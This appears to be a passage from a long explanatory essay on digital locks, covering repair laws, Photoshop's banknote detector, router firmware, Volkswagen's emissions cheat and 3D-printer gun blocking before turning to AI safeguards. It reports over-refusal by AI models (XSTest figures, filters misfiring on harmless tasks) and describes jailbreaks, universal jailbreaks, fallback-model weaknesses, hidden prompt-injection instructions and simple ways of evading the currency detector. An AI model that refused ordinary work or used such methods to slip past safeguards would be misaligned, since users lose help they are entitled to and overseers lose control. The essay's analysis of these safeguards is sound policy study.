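Deere changed its practices under pressure from antitrust suits, and no state used a repair statute against it. As of August 2026, Techdirt had not seen any state enforce its repair law, although some of the laws were several years old. In Texas, Connecticut and Kansas, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a repair shop that cannot get a part has to persuade a busy public office to take up its complaint.

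The first lawsuits came from Acme Revival, a company that connects customers with repair technicians. In August 2026 it announced that it was suing Toast, a maker of restaurant payment terminals, under Colorado's law. It also sued Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras, and Blackmagic Design, which makes film cameras. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) reports that Acme had received hundreds of requests to repair Toast devices, and that Acme says it could not complete some of them because Toast would not supply what it needed. The cases may show whether private firms can enforce repair laws that states have not enforced.

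The European Union gave makers more responsibility for repairs than American states did. Its repair directive, which the European Parliament approved in April 2024 by 584 votes to 3, applies from 31 July 2026. Makers of listed products, such as washing machines, phones and vacuum cleaners, must repair them on request at a reasonable price, even after the guarantee has expired. They may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate reason, which can include protecting intellectual property. A customer who chooses repair under the guarantee gets another year of cover. American laws mainly help people who want to repair a product themselves or take it to a local shop, whereas the directive also helps those who want the maker to fix it.

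### Why repair won where critics of DRM lost

Critics of section 1201 were mostly programmers, librarians and professors, and much of the harm they described consisted of products that nobody had been allowed to build. A farmer, by contrast, could show a legislator a stopped combine and an invoice. Farmers and garage owners also live in almost every electoral district and vote for both parties. The FTC sued Deere under a Democratic majority. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, dissented because he thought the suit disrupted settlement talks, but as chairman he later settled it on terms that gave farmers most of what the FTC had sought.

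Numbers and sympathy were not always enough for farmers to win, because dealers are local businesses too. Richard Holtorf, a Republican legislator and farmer in Colorado, told Fortune he felt pulled between his farming constituents and the dealerships. Farmers lost in Montana, where the dealers' lobbyist called a repair bill "a blunt instrument" and recommended voluntary agreements instead, as the Missoula Current reported. Unlike the farmers, the car campaign had money from parts retailers, who stood to lose sales if independent garages closed. Few businesses had comparable reasons to pay for a campaign against DRM.

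The repair movement also asked for less than critics of DRM had. Those critics wanted people to be free to break locks for any lawful purpose, and film studios believed this would expose their entire business to copying. Repairers asked for parts, manuals and tools that makers already supplied to their dealers. A maker could agree and keep its locks, as Apple did in California. The Deere order likewise defines the tools owners need as those that restore a machine to "factory specifications". It lets a farmer install Deere's software on a new controller but gives him no right to change that software.

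## Locks meant to protect other people: banknotes, radios, engines and guns (2004–2026)

Deere told legislators that open repair would lead owners to defeat emissions controls. Whatever its motive, the company was appealing to the interests of people who neither made nor owned the tractor. Most locks in the earlier disputes protected a seller's income, but governments and companies have defended a few as protection for third parties. AI developers often give the same reason for their models' refusals.

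### Photoshop and the $20 bill

By the late 1990s, someone with a scanner and a colour printer could forge a banknote good enough to fool a hurried cashier. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large economies, authorized work on a way to prevent this. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) describes the result, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note. Twenty-seven central banks and note-printing authorities developed it, and several large manufacturers adopted it voluntarily.

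Adobe built the system into its image editor Photoshop CS without telling customers. It admitted this in January 2004, after a customer complained in an online forum that the $649 program behaved strangely when opening a picture of a $20 bill. According to CRN's *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*, Adobe had kept quiet at the request of international bankers. The central banks would not explain how the system worked or name the other companies using it, because they feared counterfeiters would try to defeat it.

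Steven Murdoch, a researcher at Cambridge, tested the detector by giving it altered images. Colour photocopiers look for the EURion constellation, a pattern of five small circles that many central banks hide in their notes. On the $20 bill of the time, the zeros in small yellow 20s formed the pattern. *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004) reported that the new image software used a different test. The software accepted one image from a £10 note, though it contained every known instance of the pattern. When Murdoch added a single column of pixels at the edge, the software rejected the image, even with the circles blanked out.

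The detector rarely caused problems for honest users. Murdoch could not produce a false alarm, and Adobe had rejected earlier versions because they blocked too many innocent images. This caution also made the detector easy to evade. Rotating part of a £20 note by about 11 degrees defeated it, and Murdoch thought it would be fairly easy to alter Photoshop to skip the check. People who needed a picture of a note for a lawful purpose could ask a central bank for one.

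It is hard to tell how much forgery the system prevented. The US Secret Service said in 2014 that inkjet and laser printers had produced nearly 60 percent of the fake money it recovered in the country in 2013, up from under 1 percent in 1995. People might have printed even more without the detector, which probably works best against those who would forge a note on a whim.

Security experts disagreed about the secrecy. Bruce Schneier praised the technology, while Gene Spafford of Purdue University asked how closely Adobe had been able to study code it had not written. Murdoch answered that Adobe had received neither the source code nor the details of the method, so it could not fully check what it was selling. Customers also feared that Adobe would later block copyrighted or adult images. That does not seem to have happened with this detector, since Adobe's help page *Photoshop and CDS* describes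 a system for banknotes only.

### Router makers lock more than the radio

Wi-Fi routers share part of the 5 GHz band with weather radars that airports use to detect dangerous winds. A router using those frequencies must check for radar signals and change channel if it detects any. An owner who replaces the router's firmware may be able to turn this check off or increase its transmitting power. In 2014 the FCC therefore required manufacturers of 5 GHz equipment to secure the software that controls the radio.

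In guidance issued in March 2015, the agency asked manufacturers how they would prevent the installation of third-party firmware and named DD-WRT, a popular free replacement. Slashdot's *FCC Requires TP-Link To Support Open Source Router Firmware* called this a mistake, because the rules required manufacturers to protect only certain radio settings. But a cheap router often runs the radio and everything else from one piece of firmware, so it was simpler for a manufacturer to block all other firmware than to separate the radio controls from the rest.

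Lawful users lost a good deal, because many had installed free firmware to fix security flaws after the manufacturer stopped issuing updates, or to build neighbourhood networks. In October 2015 Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, and about 260 other experts proposed requiring manufacturers to publish their source code and supply security updates instead. The next month the FCC rewrote its guidance to make clear that it was not banning third-party firmware. TP-Link, a large manufacturer, nevertheless blocked such firmware on its routers.

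The FCC then caught TP-Link breaking a different rule. Permitted power levels vary between countries, and making a separate model for each country would be very difficult for manufacturers (CommLawBlog, 2016). TP-Link's routers instead had a country setting, which American users could change to get more power than US rules allowed. The violation was in the older 2.4 GHz band, and users didn't need unofficial firmware to exceed the limit because the setting was in TP-Link's own menu.

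TP-Link agreed in August 2016 to pay $200,000. According to Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers*, it also promised to work with open-source programmers and chip manufacturers so that customers could install other firmware, in exchange for avoiding further penalties. SpeedGuide quoted Travis LeBlanc, the FCC's enforcement chief, as saying that manufacturers had to protect the radio settings but that "users are otherwise free to customize their routers". EFF welcomed the settlement as partly fixing an unintended consequence. However, the settlement bound only TP-Link, and the company's promise to work with programmers did not guarantee customers a usable router.

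The FCC had also dealt with radar interference by punishing those responsible. Many of its cases involved internet providers' outdoor equipment, which inspectors could locate from its transmissions. This suggests that locking home routers completely would have done little to protect airport radar.

### Exhaust controls and the Volkswagen episode

Diesel engines emit soot and nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs of people who live near roads. The Clean Air Act forbids anyone to remove or disable a vehicle's emissions controls, or to sell parts whose main effect is to defeat them. A computer runs both the engine and the controls, so tampering often means rewriting its software, which the manufacturer's digital lock makes harder.

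Neither has stopped people from removing the emissions controls. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people had removed them from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, roughly 15 percent of the trucks sold with them. The controls also cause problems for owners who leave them alone, because many diesel machines cut their own power when a sensor fails or when they run out of the fluid that treats the exhaust. In August 2025 the EPA asked manufacturers to change their software so that the machines would lose power less suddenly.

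In the 2015 round of the three-yearly procedure for exemptions from section 1201, EFF asked for permission to break the locks on car software for repair, modification and security research. General Motors opposed the request, according to *Right to Jailbreak Auto Software May be a Moot Point*, a post on The Illusion of More, a blog that generally supports strong copyright. The post still criticized the carmakers' claims as anti-competitive. It also predicted that cars would become parts of a shared, automated traffic system, which would leave owners less freedom to service them anyway.

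In July the EPA wrote to the Copyright Office to oppose the exemption. It argued that owners would use their access to get more power or better fuel economy, and that these changes would make the exhaust dirtier.

On 18 September, nine weeks later, the EPA accused Volkswagen of using software in about 482,000 diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. The software compared the car's speed, steering and running time with the pattern of the official test, and ran the full pollution controls only when they matched. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

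In late October the Librarian of Congress granted the exemption, which covered repair, lawful modification and security research. It took effect a year later, giving the EPA and other agencies time to prepare. It did not permit violations of environmental law.

The EPA had defended the lock as protection against dishonest owners, but the lock also made it risky for outsiders to look for the code Volkswagen was using to deceive the EPA. Such a lock protects the public from owners only if the public can trust the manufacturer. Volkswagen had more to gain from cheating than any driver did, and one decision by the company affected hundreds of thousands of cars.

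Open software would not necessarily have exposed Volkswagen sooner. Engineers at West Virginia University had found the excess pollution by 2014 without reading any code, by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Computer scientists in Germany and California later located the cheating routine in Volkswagen's firmware, but by then they knew what to look for. The EPA still had reason to worry about owners, since its later estimate of tampered pickups exceeds the number of cars in its September accusation. It could have addressed both concerns better by treating inspection and modification separately, because a researcher can read a copy of the software without being able to install a changed version on a car.

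### 3D printers that have to recognize a gun

A 3D printer builds an object in layers, usually of plastic, from a digital design. People can download designs for gun parts and print them at home, without the background check or serial number that a licensed sale involves. Kiowa County Press' *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* reports that police recovered and traced about 92,700 suspected homemade guns from 2017 to 2023 and linked them to 1,692 homicide-related offences. These figures include guns assembled from kits and do not show how many were printed. According to a report by Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, cited in California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024, but without the starting number this gives little indication of how common they are.

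New York and California passed laws in 2026 that may require printers to refuse such jobs. Washington State legislators considered a similar bill, but the law the governor signed in March punishes people who use the machines to make certain guns.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | May 2026, as part of the state budget | September 2026 |
| What the printer must do | Check every file and refuse firearms and illegal gun parts | Check every file and refuse firearms and devices that turn a gun into a machine gun |
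| What must happen first | A working group recommends standards and the state issues rules | ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible, and the state issues rules |
| When the sales ban starts | One year after the rules | One year after the rules |
| Way out | No rules while the working group finds blocking infeasible | The state may stop checking if ASTM has published nothing by July 2029 |
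| Main exceptions | Buyers with both state and federal gun licences | Printers used only to make film and stage props |

New York's definition of a 3D printer, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, also covers computer-controlled machines that cut an object out of a block. The state may keep a library of gun designs that developers can use to test their software. Under the companion statute, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 396-EEEE*, a violation can cost $5,000 per product, and an exempt buyer must first have the attorney general check both licences.

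California weakened its bill before passing it. The June version would have created a list of approved 3D printers and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology with intent to make guns. The text the governor signed, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), contains neither provision. Morales (2026) reports in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* that existing machines are exempt. Owners can keep their old printers, but once the ban begins, the text forbids selling any printer without the blocking technology and makes no exception for second-hand ones.

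Gun parts are harder for a machine to detect than banknotes, although Alvin Bragg, Manhattan's district attorney, told ABC7 New York that the gun block would resemble the limit on printing US currency. A central bank can put marks in its notes for machines to find, and a forger has to keep the note's appearance or nobody will accept it. A gun part only has to work, so its designer can change its outside or print it in two pieces. Harmless objects can also resemble gun parts. In an interview for *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026), Rory Mir of EFF gave the examples of pipes and an S-shaped wall hanger, which could look like the part that makes a rifle fire automatically.

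It also matters where the check runs. A program called a slicer cuts the shape in a design file into layers and turns them into movement commands, which the printer follows. If the check runs in the printer, it has to reconstruct the shape from those commands, which is demanding for the small processor in a cheap machine. If it runs in the slicer, the printer has to reject commands from every other slicer, or users could avoid the check by switching programs. California's June version allowed either approach. EFF warned that tying printers to one program would let manufacturers copy HP's treatment of ink, and that sending designs to a remote server for checking would expose users' work.

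Even an accurate detector could block many more harmless objects than gun parts. Suppose that one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, and that the detector catches 95 percent of gun parts but wrongly blocks one harmless job in 1,000. Out of 10 million jobs, it would stop 95 of the 100 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless jobs, or more than 100 harmless jobs for each gun part it stops. These rates are invented, and the real ones will depend on standards that the two states do not yet have.

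Supporters answer that the software need not be perfect. The June version of California's bill explicitly barred the standards from requiring a perfect detection rate. Barros Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that supporters are betting a refusal will discourage most people who would otherwise try. This is plausible for a curious teenager, but less so for someone who makes guns to sell. Julian Chultarsky told Lieb that software for comparing shapes is ready for the task, but Chultarsky works for a company that develops it.

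The Association of 3D Printing, a trade group, supports both states' legislation, but its chairman, Bill Decker, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called it a political statement. EFF and the National Rifle Association, which seldom campaign together, both opposed the laws. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, considers California's law "effectively neutered" because he believes reliable detection is impossible, so ASTM will never publish a standard. He may be too confident, since ASTM could publish a standard that requires only modest performance. In New York, EFF worries that established manufacturers could join the working group and favour rules that shut out new competitors.

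### Punishing the act or restricting the machine

Colorado's 2026 law forbids people to make printed guns, while New York punishes people who make them and also plans to stop printers from producing them. William Sack of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, told the news service Stateline that "the individual committing the crime is the problem". In the same article, Monisha Henley of Everytown, a gun-control group, said that the law should deal with the source.

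Punishing the act leaves lawful users alone, but it deters only people who think they may be caught. In a simple model introduced by the economist Gary Becker in 1968, an offender compares the gain from a crime, G, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the chance of suffering it, p. The threat works if

p × F > G

If a forger expects to gain $1,000 and has a one-in-100 chance of being caught, the penalty must be equivalent to a loss of more than $100,000 to deter him. A legislature can raise the penalty to make up for a low chance of capture, but only to a point, because a poor offender cannot pay a huge fine and someone who expects to die in an attack does not fear prison.

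Restricting the machine is worth considering for the offences that remain. Let n be the number of attempts that punishment does not deter, s the share of them that the lock stops, and H the harm each would do. Let N be the number of lawful uses and c the average cost the lock adds to each. The lock does more good than harm if

n × s × H > N × c

H is large when the harm is severe or irreversible, because a court can order a forger to repay money but cannot bring back a murder victim. n is large when offenders are hard to catch. But s and c depend on the lock itself, so a more severe harm does not make a detector more accurate.

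The banknote detector passes this test fairly easily. One forged note does little harm, and the victim can in principle be repaid, but the detector barely inconvenienced honest users. Interference with an airport's radar could be far worse, which justifies protecting the radio settings. Blocking all other firmware made every router less useful and added little safety, since the FCC could find an offender by tracing the transmitter's signal.

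Tampered engines are harder to judge. Half a million tampered trucks add a lot of pollution, though each adds little, and the police seldom notice an altered engine. The EPA has therefore pursued the companies that sell the tampering kits, which are fewer and easier to find than their customers. This is still punishment, but a case against one seller can address many offences.

Judged by harm alone, the case for restricting the machine is strongest for guns. Death is irreversible, and the police may never find out who made a gun that has no serial number. But it is unclear how many gun parts a detector would stop, and a determined person can use an older printer or build one. Both states sensibly made their bans depend on proof that blocking is feasible, but neither requires proof that it would prevent enough harm to justify the burden on people printing pipes and wall hangers.

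Some alternatives fall between the two remedies. *DRM, guardrails, and the right to be stupid*, an essay in Free Software Magazine, considers a driver who wants to change the software of his anti-lock brakes for off-road racing. It suggests putting a small physical switch inside the case, under a seal that breaks when the case is opened. The owner could then take the risk, and a later buyer could see that he had. The seal would protect a buyer who can inspect it, but not a pedestrian or someone breathing the exhaust.

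Another option is to make offenders easier to catch. Many colour laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each page that investigators can read to find the printer's serial number. Kiowa County Press describes Australian research on whether the chemistry of the plastic used in 3D printing could similarly help link a seized gun to its source. With tracing, owners can use their machines freely and are punished only for misuse, but they lose some privacy, because the yellow dots can identify the printer used for an anonymous pamphlet as easily as the one used for a forged note.

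## How AI developers limit what a model does for its user (2022–2026)

A general AI model may receive requests about anything, whereas a 3D printer that blocks gun parts has to recognize only one kind of object. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers have therefore put safeguards at several points between a customer's account and the model's answer. A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop a model from giving certain help. Users of a hosted model can't remove these safeguards by opening a device, because the model runs on someone else's servers.

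### One request, step by step

Suppose a small firm's network administrator uses a support assistant that a software company built on a hosted model. After reading about a flaw in the firm's web server, she asks for a short program to test whether an intruder could exploit it, but the same program would also help an intruder.

The first limits come from the usage policy that the software company accepted to get an account with the AI developer. The policy lists forbidden purposes and makes the company responsible for its customers. The administrator can read the policy but cannot negotiate it. The policy resembles Lexmark's cartridge contract, which could not bind firms that had not signed it. The administrator may not have signed anything with the AI developer either, but the developer can still end her access by cutting off the software company.

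The AI developer and the company that runs the software put their own instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of a user's message. The company may have told the model to discuss only the company's products, for example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the system prompts of its own chat apps, but most businesses keep theirs private, so a user may learn of a rule only when it blocks her request. She can complain to the software company, which can change its instructions within the AI developer's limits. Similarly, a school that manages a pupil's Chromebook decides which settings the pupil can change.

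The model itself may then refuse. It consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which the developer first adjusts so that the model predicts text well. The developer then trains it further on examples of good replies and on its own replies, scored by people or by another model applying written rules. This training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If help for burglars scores badly and help for defenders scores well, the model tends to refuse the first and give the second, although no line of code forbids anything. The administrator sees only the reply. She can reword her request, explain her job or click a button to report a bad answer, but she has nobody to appeal to. The closest older lock is Photoshop's banknote detector, whose test neither Adobe nor its customers could read. An AI developer has all of its model's parameters but cannot read from them the rule for what the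 model refuses. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, which the user of a hosted model cannot do.

Separate filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, read the request, the reply or both and estimate how likely the exchange is to be dangerous. If the score passes a threshold, the provider can block the reply, stop it halfway or pass the request to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed flagged requests on some subjects, including cybersecurity, to another model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The user cannot change the threshold, much as the owner of a 3D printer in New York will not be able to adjust the check on design files.

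A handoff to another model can be harder to notice than a refusal. In July many users thought Fable 5 had become worse. The software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside testing firm needed a day to find that the model had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Finally, the provider can review an account's conversations for patterns, such as repeated attempts to break into other people's systems, and warn or suspend the user. The user can usually appeal, but the provider hears the appeal. Sony could similarly keep PlayStation owners who declined its update out of online play. Suspension, like the police radar and unlike the speed bump, punishes people after the act, and some of them open new accounts.

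The administrator may therefore get past the model's trained refusal, only for the output filter to stop the reply. People jailbreak a model by wording a request so that its safeguards fail, for instance by presenting the request as fiction. Courts have not yet settled whether jailbreaking a model is illegal circumvention.

### Who outranks whom

The instructions in a conversation can conflict, so AI companies publish rules about whose instructions prevail. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. "Developers" are the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Neither they nor users can override rules at the root and system levels. The root rules include a ban on helping to create biological or nuclear weapons. Guidelines are defaults that a user can change by asking.

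According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, whatever else its instructions contain. It should generally insult a user who asks to be "roasted", because the request outranks a low-level default against abusive language. The Model Spec also allows partial help, which OpenAI calls safe completion. The model might tell the administrator what the flaw is and how to repair it, but not provide a working attack program.

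Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, names three parties whose instructions count: Anthropic, the businesses it calls operators, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the ranking is not strict, and a business that gives plainly harmful instructions loses trust. A business can restrict Claude to certain tasks or let its users change more of the defaults, but it cannot turn Claude against those users. Claude must still tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

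Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which the company opened for public comment on 14 September 2026, has the simplest order of priority. The code comes first, the policies of the business second and the user's preferences third, as Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*. A model must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code, and it must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027. Microsoft was not yet training models on it.

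| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a business nor a user may change | Root and system rules, such as the ban on help with weapons of mass destruction | Seven "hard constraints", such as the ban on serious help with such weapons | The code, including acceptance of shutdown |
| A business may change | Subject matter, persona and many other defaults | The same, and how much its users may change | Its own policies, within the code |
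| A user may change | Tone and other low-level defaults, unless the business has fixed them | Profanity, bluntness and similar defaults, unless the business has fixed them | Preferences, within the code and the business's policies |
| Text in a web page or file the model reads | No authority by default | Information, not a command | No authority by default |

The limit in the last row protects the user. If the administrator asks a model to summarize a web page, and a criminal has hidden an instruction on the page to email him the administrator's passwords, the model should ignore the instruction.

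"Neither" in the first row does not include the companies that wrote the rules, all of which can revise them. Microsoft's code covers only its own MAI models. Hennis points out that Microsoft also hosts other companies' models, so a customer has to ask which model a given product uses.

A published rule does not guarantee that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' published rules. For each statement, a program generated requests to test it and collected the model's replies. Another model from the same developer then judged whether the replies complied. Compliance fell short by as much as 20 percent. The test was lenient in one respect, because a judge from the same developer may share the tested model's misreading of the rules.

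### A judgement instead of a list

Secure boot gives the same result every time it checks the same file, and Apple can list the apps it has approved for the iPhone. A model's trained refusals vary with the wording of the request. They can even vary between two identical requests, because most models choose partly at random among likely next words. The administrator might get her program if she asks how to "verify a patch" but be refused if she asks how to "exploit a server".

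Paul Röttger and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in *XSTest*, a set of 250 harmless requests, many containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (a running program). One version of Meta's Llama 2 model refused 38 percent of them outright. Newer models do much better on such simple tests, but nobody can test every possible sentence, so neither the developer nor the user can list in advance what the model will refuse. Users of an AI model therefore lack an advantage that Judge Pillard saw in the exemptions from section 1201, which let people know beforehand what they may do.

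In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic chooses to rely on judgement in most cases, although it grants that firm rules are more predictable and harder to argue around. It prefers judgement because rules fail in situations their authors did not foresee. It also worries that a model trained to follow a narrow rule rigidly may draw the wrong general lesson from it. It keeps fixed rules for a few extreme harms, where a mistake would be worse than inflexibility.

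Judgement benefits the user because a model can take her circumstances into account, whereas a speed bump slows even an ambulance. If an administrator explains that she runs the server, the model can respond to that. But an intruder can type the same explanation, and the model has no good way to check it.

### Access for verified users

Developers have responded by checking some users outside the conversation. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes. Approved customers get the same underlying model with fewer interruptions from safeguards. Both versions cost $8 per million input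 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. New York's planned exemption for 3D printer buyers with gun licences similarly depends on who the user is.

In June 2026 Anthropic, working with the US government, offered Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. By November any organization in the two fields could apply for access.

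OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. If OpenAI's systems flagged another user's request as risky, they sent it to an older model. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse legitimate security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. It offered that model first to a smaller group of vetted security firms and researchers. Verified users still had to obey the usage policy, which banned stealing data, spreading malware and attacking systems without the owner's permission.

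For the administrator, verification is probably the best remedy available, because she proves her identity once and no longer has to contend with a classifier. It suits other people less well. Matthew Green, the computer scientist who spent years seeking an exemption for his security research, has the support of a university, but a self-taught researcher may have no organization to apply through and may not want to give a company identity documents. Verification also establishes who someone is more reliably than what they intend, and criminals can steal a verified account. The developer decides who counts as a defender, although armed forces negotiate their own terms. The Librarian of Congress has a comparable power over exemptions but must hold a public proceeding and give reasons.

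### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by stopping a harmless one. A developer can reduce either error by moving the classifier's threshold, but only by increasing the other. Suppose the classifier estimates that a request has a probability p of being harmful. Let H be the harm that a refusal would prevent and c the cost of refusing an honest user. Blocking makes sense if

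p × H > (1 − p) × c

If the harm from answering a dangerous request (H) is 10,000 times as large as the harm from refusing an honest one (c), the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous. Among requests with a one-in-1,000 chance, it would then turn away 999 honest users for each dangerous one. A filter against biological weapons can therefore work as intended even if nearly everyone it stops is harmless. But H is small if the dangerous user can find the same information in a library, and the case for blocking is then weaker.

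When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously in order to release the model "both safely and quickly". It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, and it doesn't show how widely the rate varies between users. A security specialist, for example, will set off a cybersecurity filter far more often than a novelist.

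In August Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It had evidently decided that most of what it was blocking two months earlier was acceptable. It still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

In September, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model has to complete by typing commands into a computer. The two have identical parameters, so the safeguards account for any difference beyond chance. Fable scored 5.1 points lower. According to paddo, the lost tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The filters probably misfired more often than the gap suggests, because the weaker model that takes over when a filter triggers can complete some of the tasks.

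Measuring the opposite error is harder, because attackers keep changing their methods. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts and sent them to a Claude model. Adding classifiers reduced the share of attempts that got harmful help from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took about 24 percent more computing power. Anthropic then invited the public to try to make a demonstration version answer eight forbidden chemistry questions. Within a week, four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question.

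In January 2026, Anthropic described a cheaper version of the system that refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Specialists spent 1,700 hours attacking it (red-teaming) and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Fable 5's safeguards intervened far more often, but the two rates are not directly comparable because one is a share of sessions and the other is a share of individual requests.

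Outside testers have also found models harder to jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had still found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. For biological misuse, its experts took about ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A delay that long would deter many amateurs, but not a well-funded group.

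Blocking a known attack is weak evidence that a safeguard will block the next one. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026 after someone found a way around its safeguards. When the model returned in July, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers only the one technique. Handing requests to a fallback model creates another weakness. In Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, paddo notes, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

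### Why developers keep the final say

The developers' main argument is that some of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. A user who asks for blunt criticism bears the consequences herself, so OpenAI and Anthropic allow it. Releasing a dangerous virus would kill strangers, and no later penalty could undo that. The same argument is made for restricting guns rather than relying on punishment, and it is strongest for the few harms that all three documents treat as extreme. OpenAI says it keeps its set of fixed rules small to leave users and businesses as much freedom as it safely can.

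Anthropic and Microsoft add a reason for control that no printer maker had. A model that acts on its own can have flaws its developer did not intend, so somebody must be able to stop and correct it. The developer might lose that ability if a user could switch off the control or a criminal could get the model to ignore it. This reason supports keeping control over shutdown and correction, but it does not by itself justify a developer's decision about which chemistry questions a model answers.

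A developer that hosts its model can also quickly loosen a limit that is too strict. Anthropic relaxed the biology filter for every user within two months, whereas Green waited three years for a workable exemption. But the developer can tighten a limit overnight too, and users cannot keep the old version the way an HP customer can by declining an update.

The most serious objection is that the same safeguards can also protect a developer's commercial interests. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use the models' output to develop competing AI models. A developer can enforce that rule with the accounts, training and classifiers it uses to block help with weapons, and a user who receives a vague refusal cannot tell which purpose it served. HP's cartridge check raised the same difficulty because HP had mixed reasons for it.

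Yuval Shany, a legal scholar at Oxford, credits Anthropic with openness for disclosing even "the general precedence" of its interests over those of users and businesses (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). "General precedence" slightly overstates what the constitution says. It ranks Anthropic's instructions highest and asks Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company, but it also tells Claude to give Anthropic's interests no other special weight when it informs or advises people, and to assess the company's products as candidly as anyone else's. Users have to take much of this on trust, since they cannot inspect the training.

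Hennis advises businesses to treat Microsoft's code as evidence of what the company intends and to test the models against it. An individual user could do something similar if each refusal came with a notice identifying the rule behind it and whether the AI developer or the business had set it. The administrator would then know whether to apply for verified access, complain to the software company or give up. An attacker could also use the notice to learn which safeguard to work on, so a developer might reasonably leave out the details for weapons, but that reason doesn't justify hiding a rule against competitors.

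## Is getting past an AI safeguard illegal circumvention? (2023–2026)

Researchers often have to get past a chatbot's safeguards to find out whether it discriminates by race or will produce harmful material. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office to exempt research into bias in generative AI models from section 1201, the federal ban on breaking digital locks. An exemption already protected people who look for security flaws, such as Matthew Green, but a model can give biased answers without having a security flaw.

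Weiss's supporters widened the request to "trustworthiness" research, meaning tests for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful output. They included the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection for good-faith hackers, and researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters supporting AI research that goes beyond security. NTIA (2024), the telecommunications agency that advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, supported the exemption if the researchers were breaking digital locks. If they were not, it wanted the Office to say so explicitly, because the uncertainty itself burdened research.

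Most of the opponents had taken part in earlier rounds. They included trade associations for films, music, news and video games, the bodies that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption, and an association of app developers. NTIA lists no AI developers among them. The DVD and Blu-ray licensing bodies feared that the exemption would cover disc players and televisions, because manufacturers were adding AI to them. Opponents also argued that the researchers had not identified any lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the terms they accepted when they opened an account. A lawyer for the film and music groups told a hearing in April 2024 that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability".

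### Accounts, rate limits and safeguards

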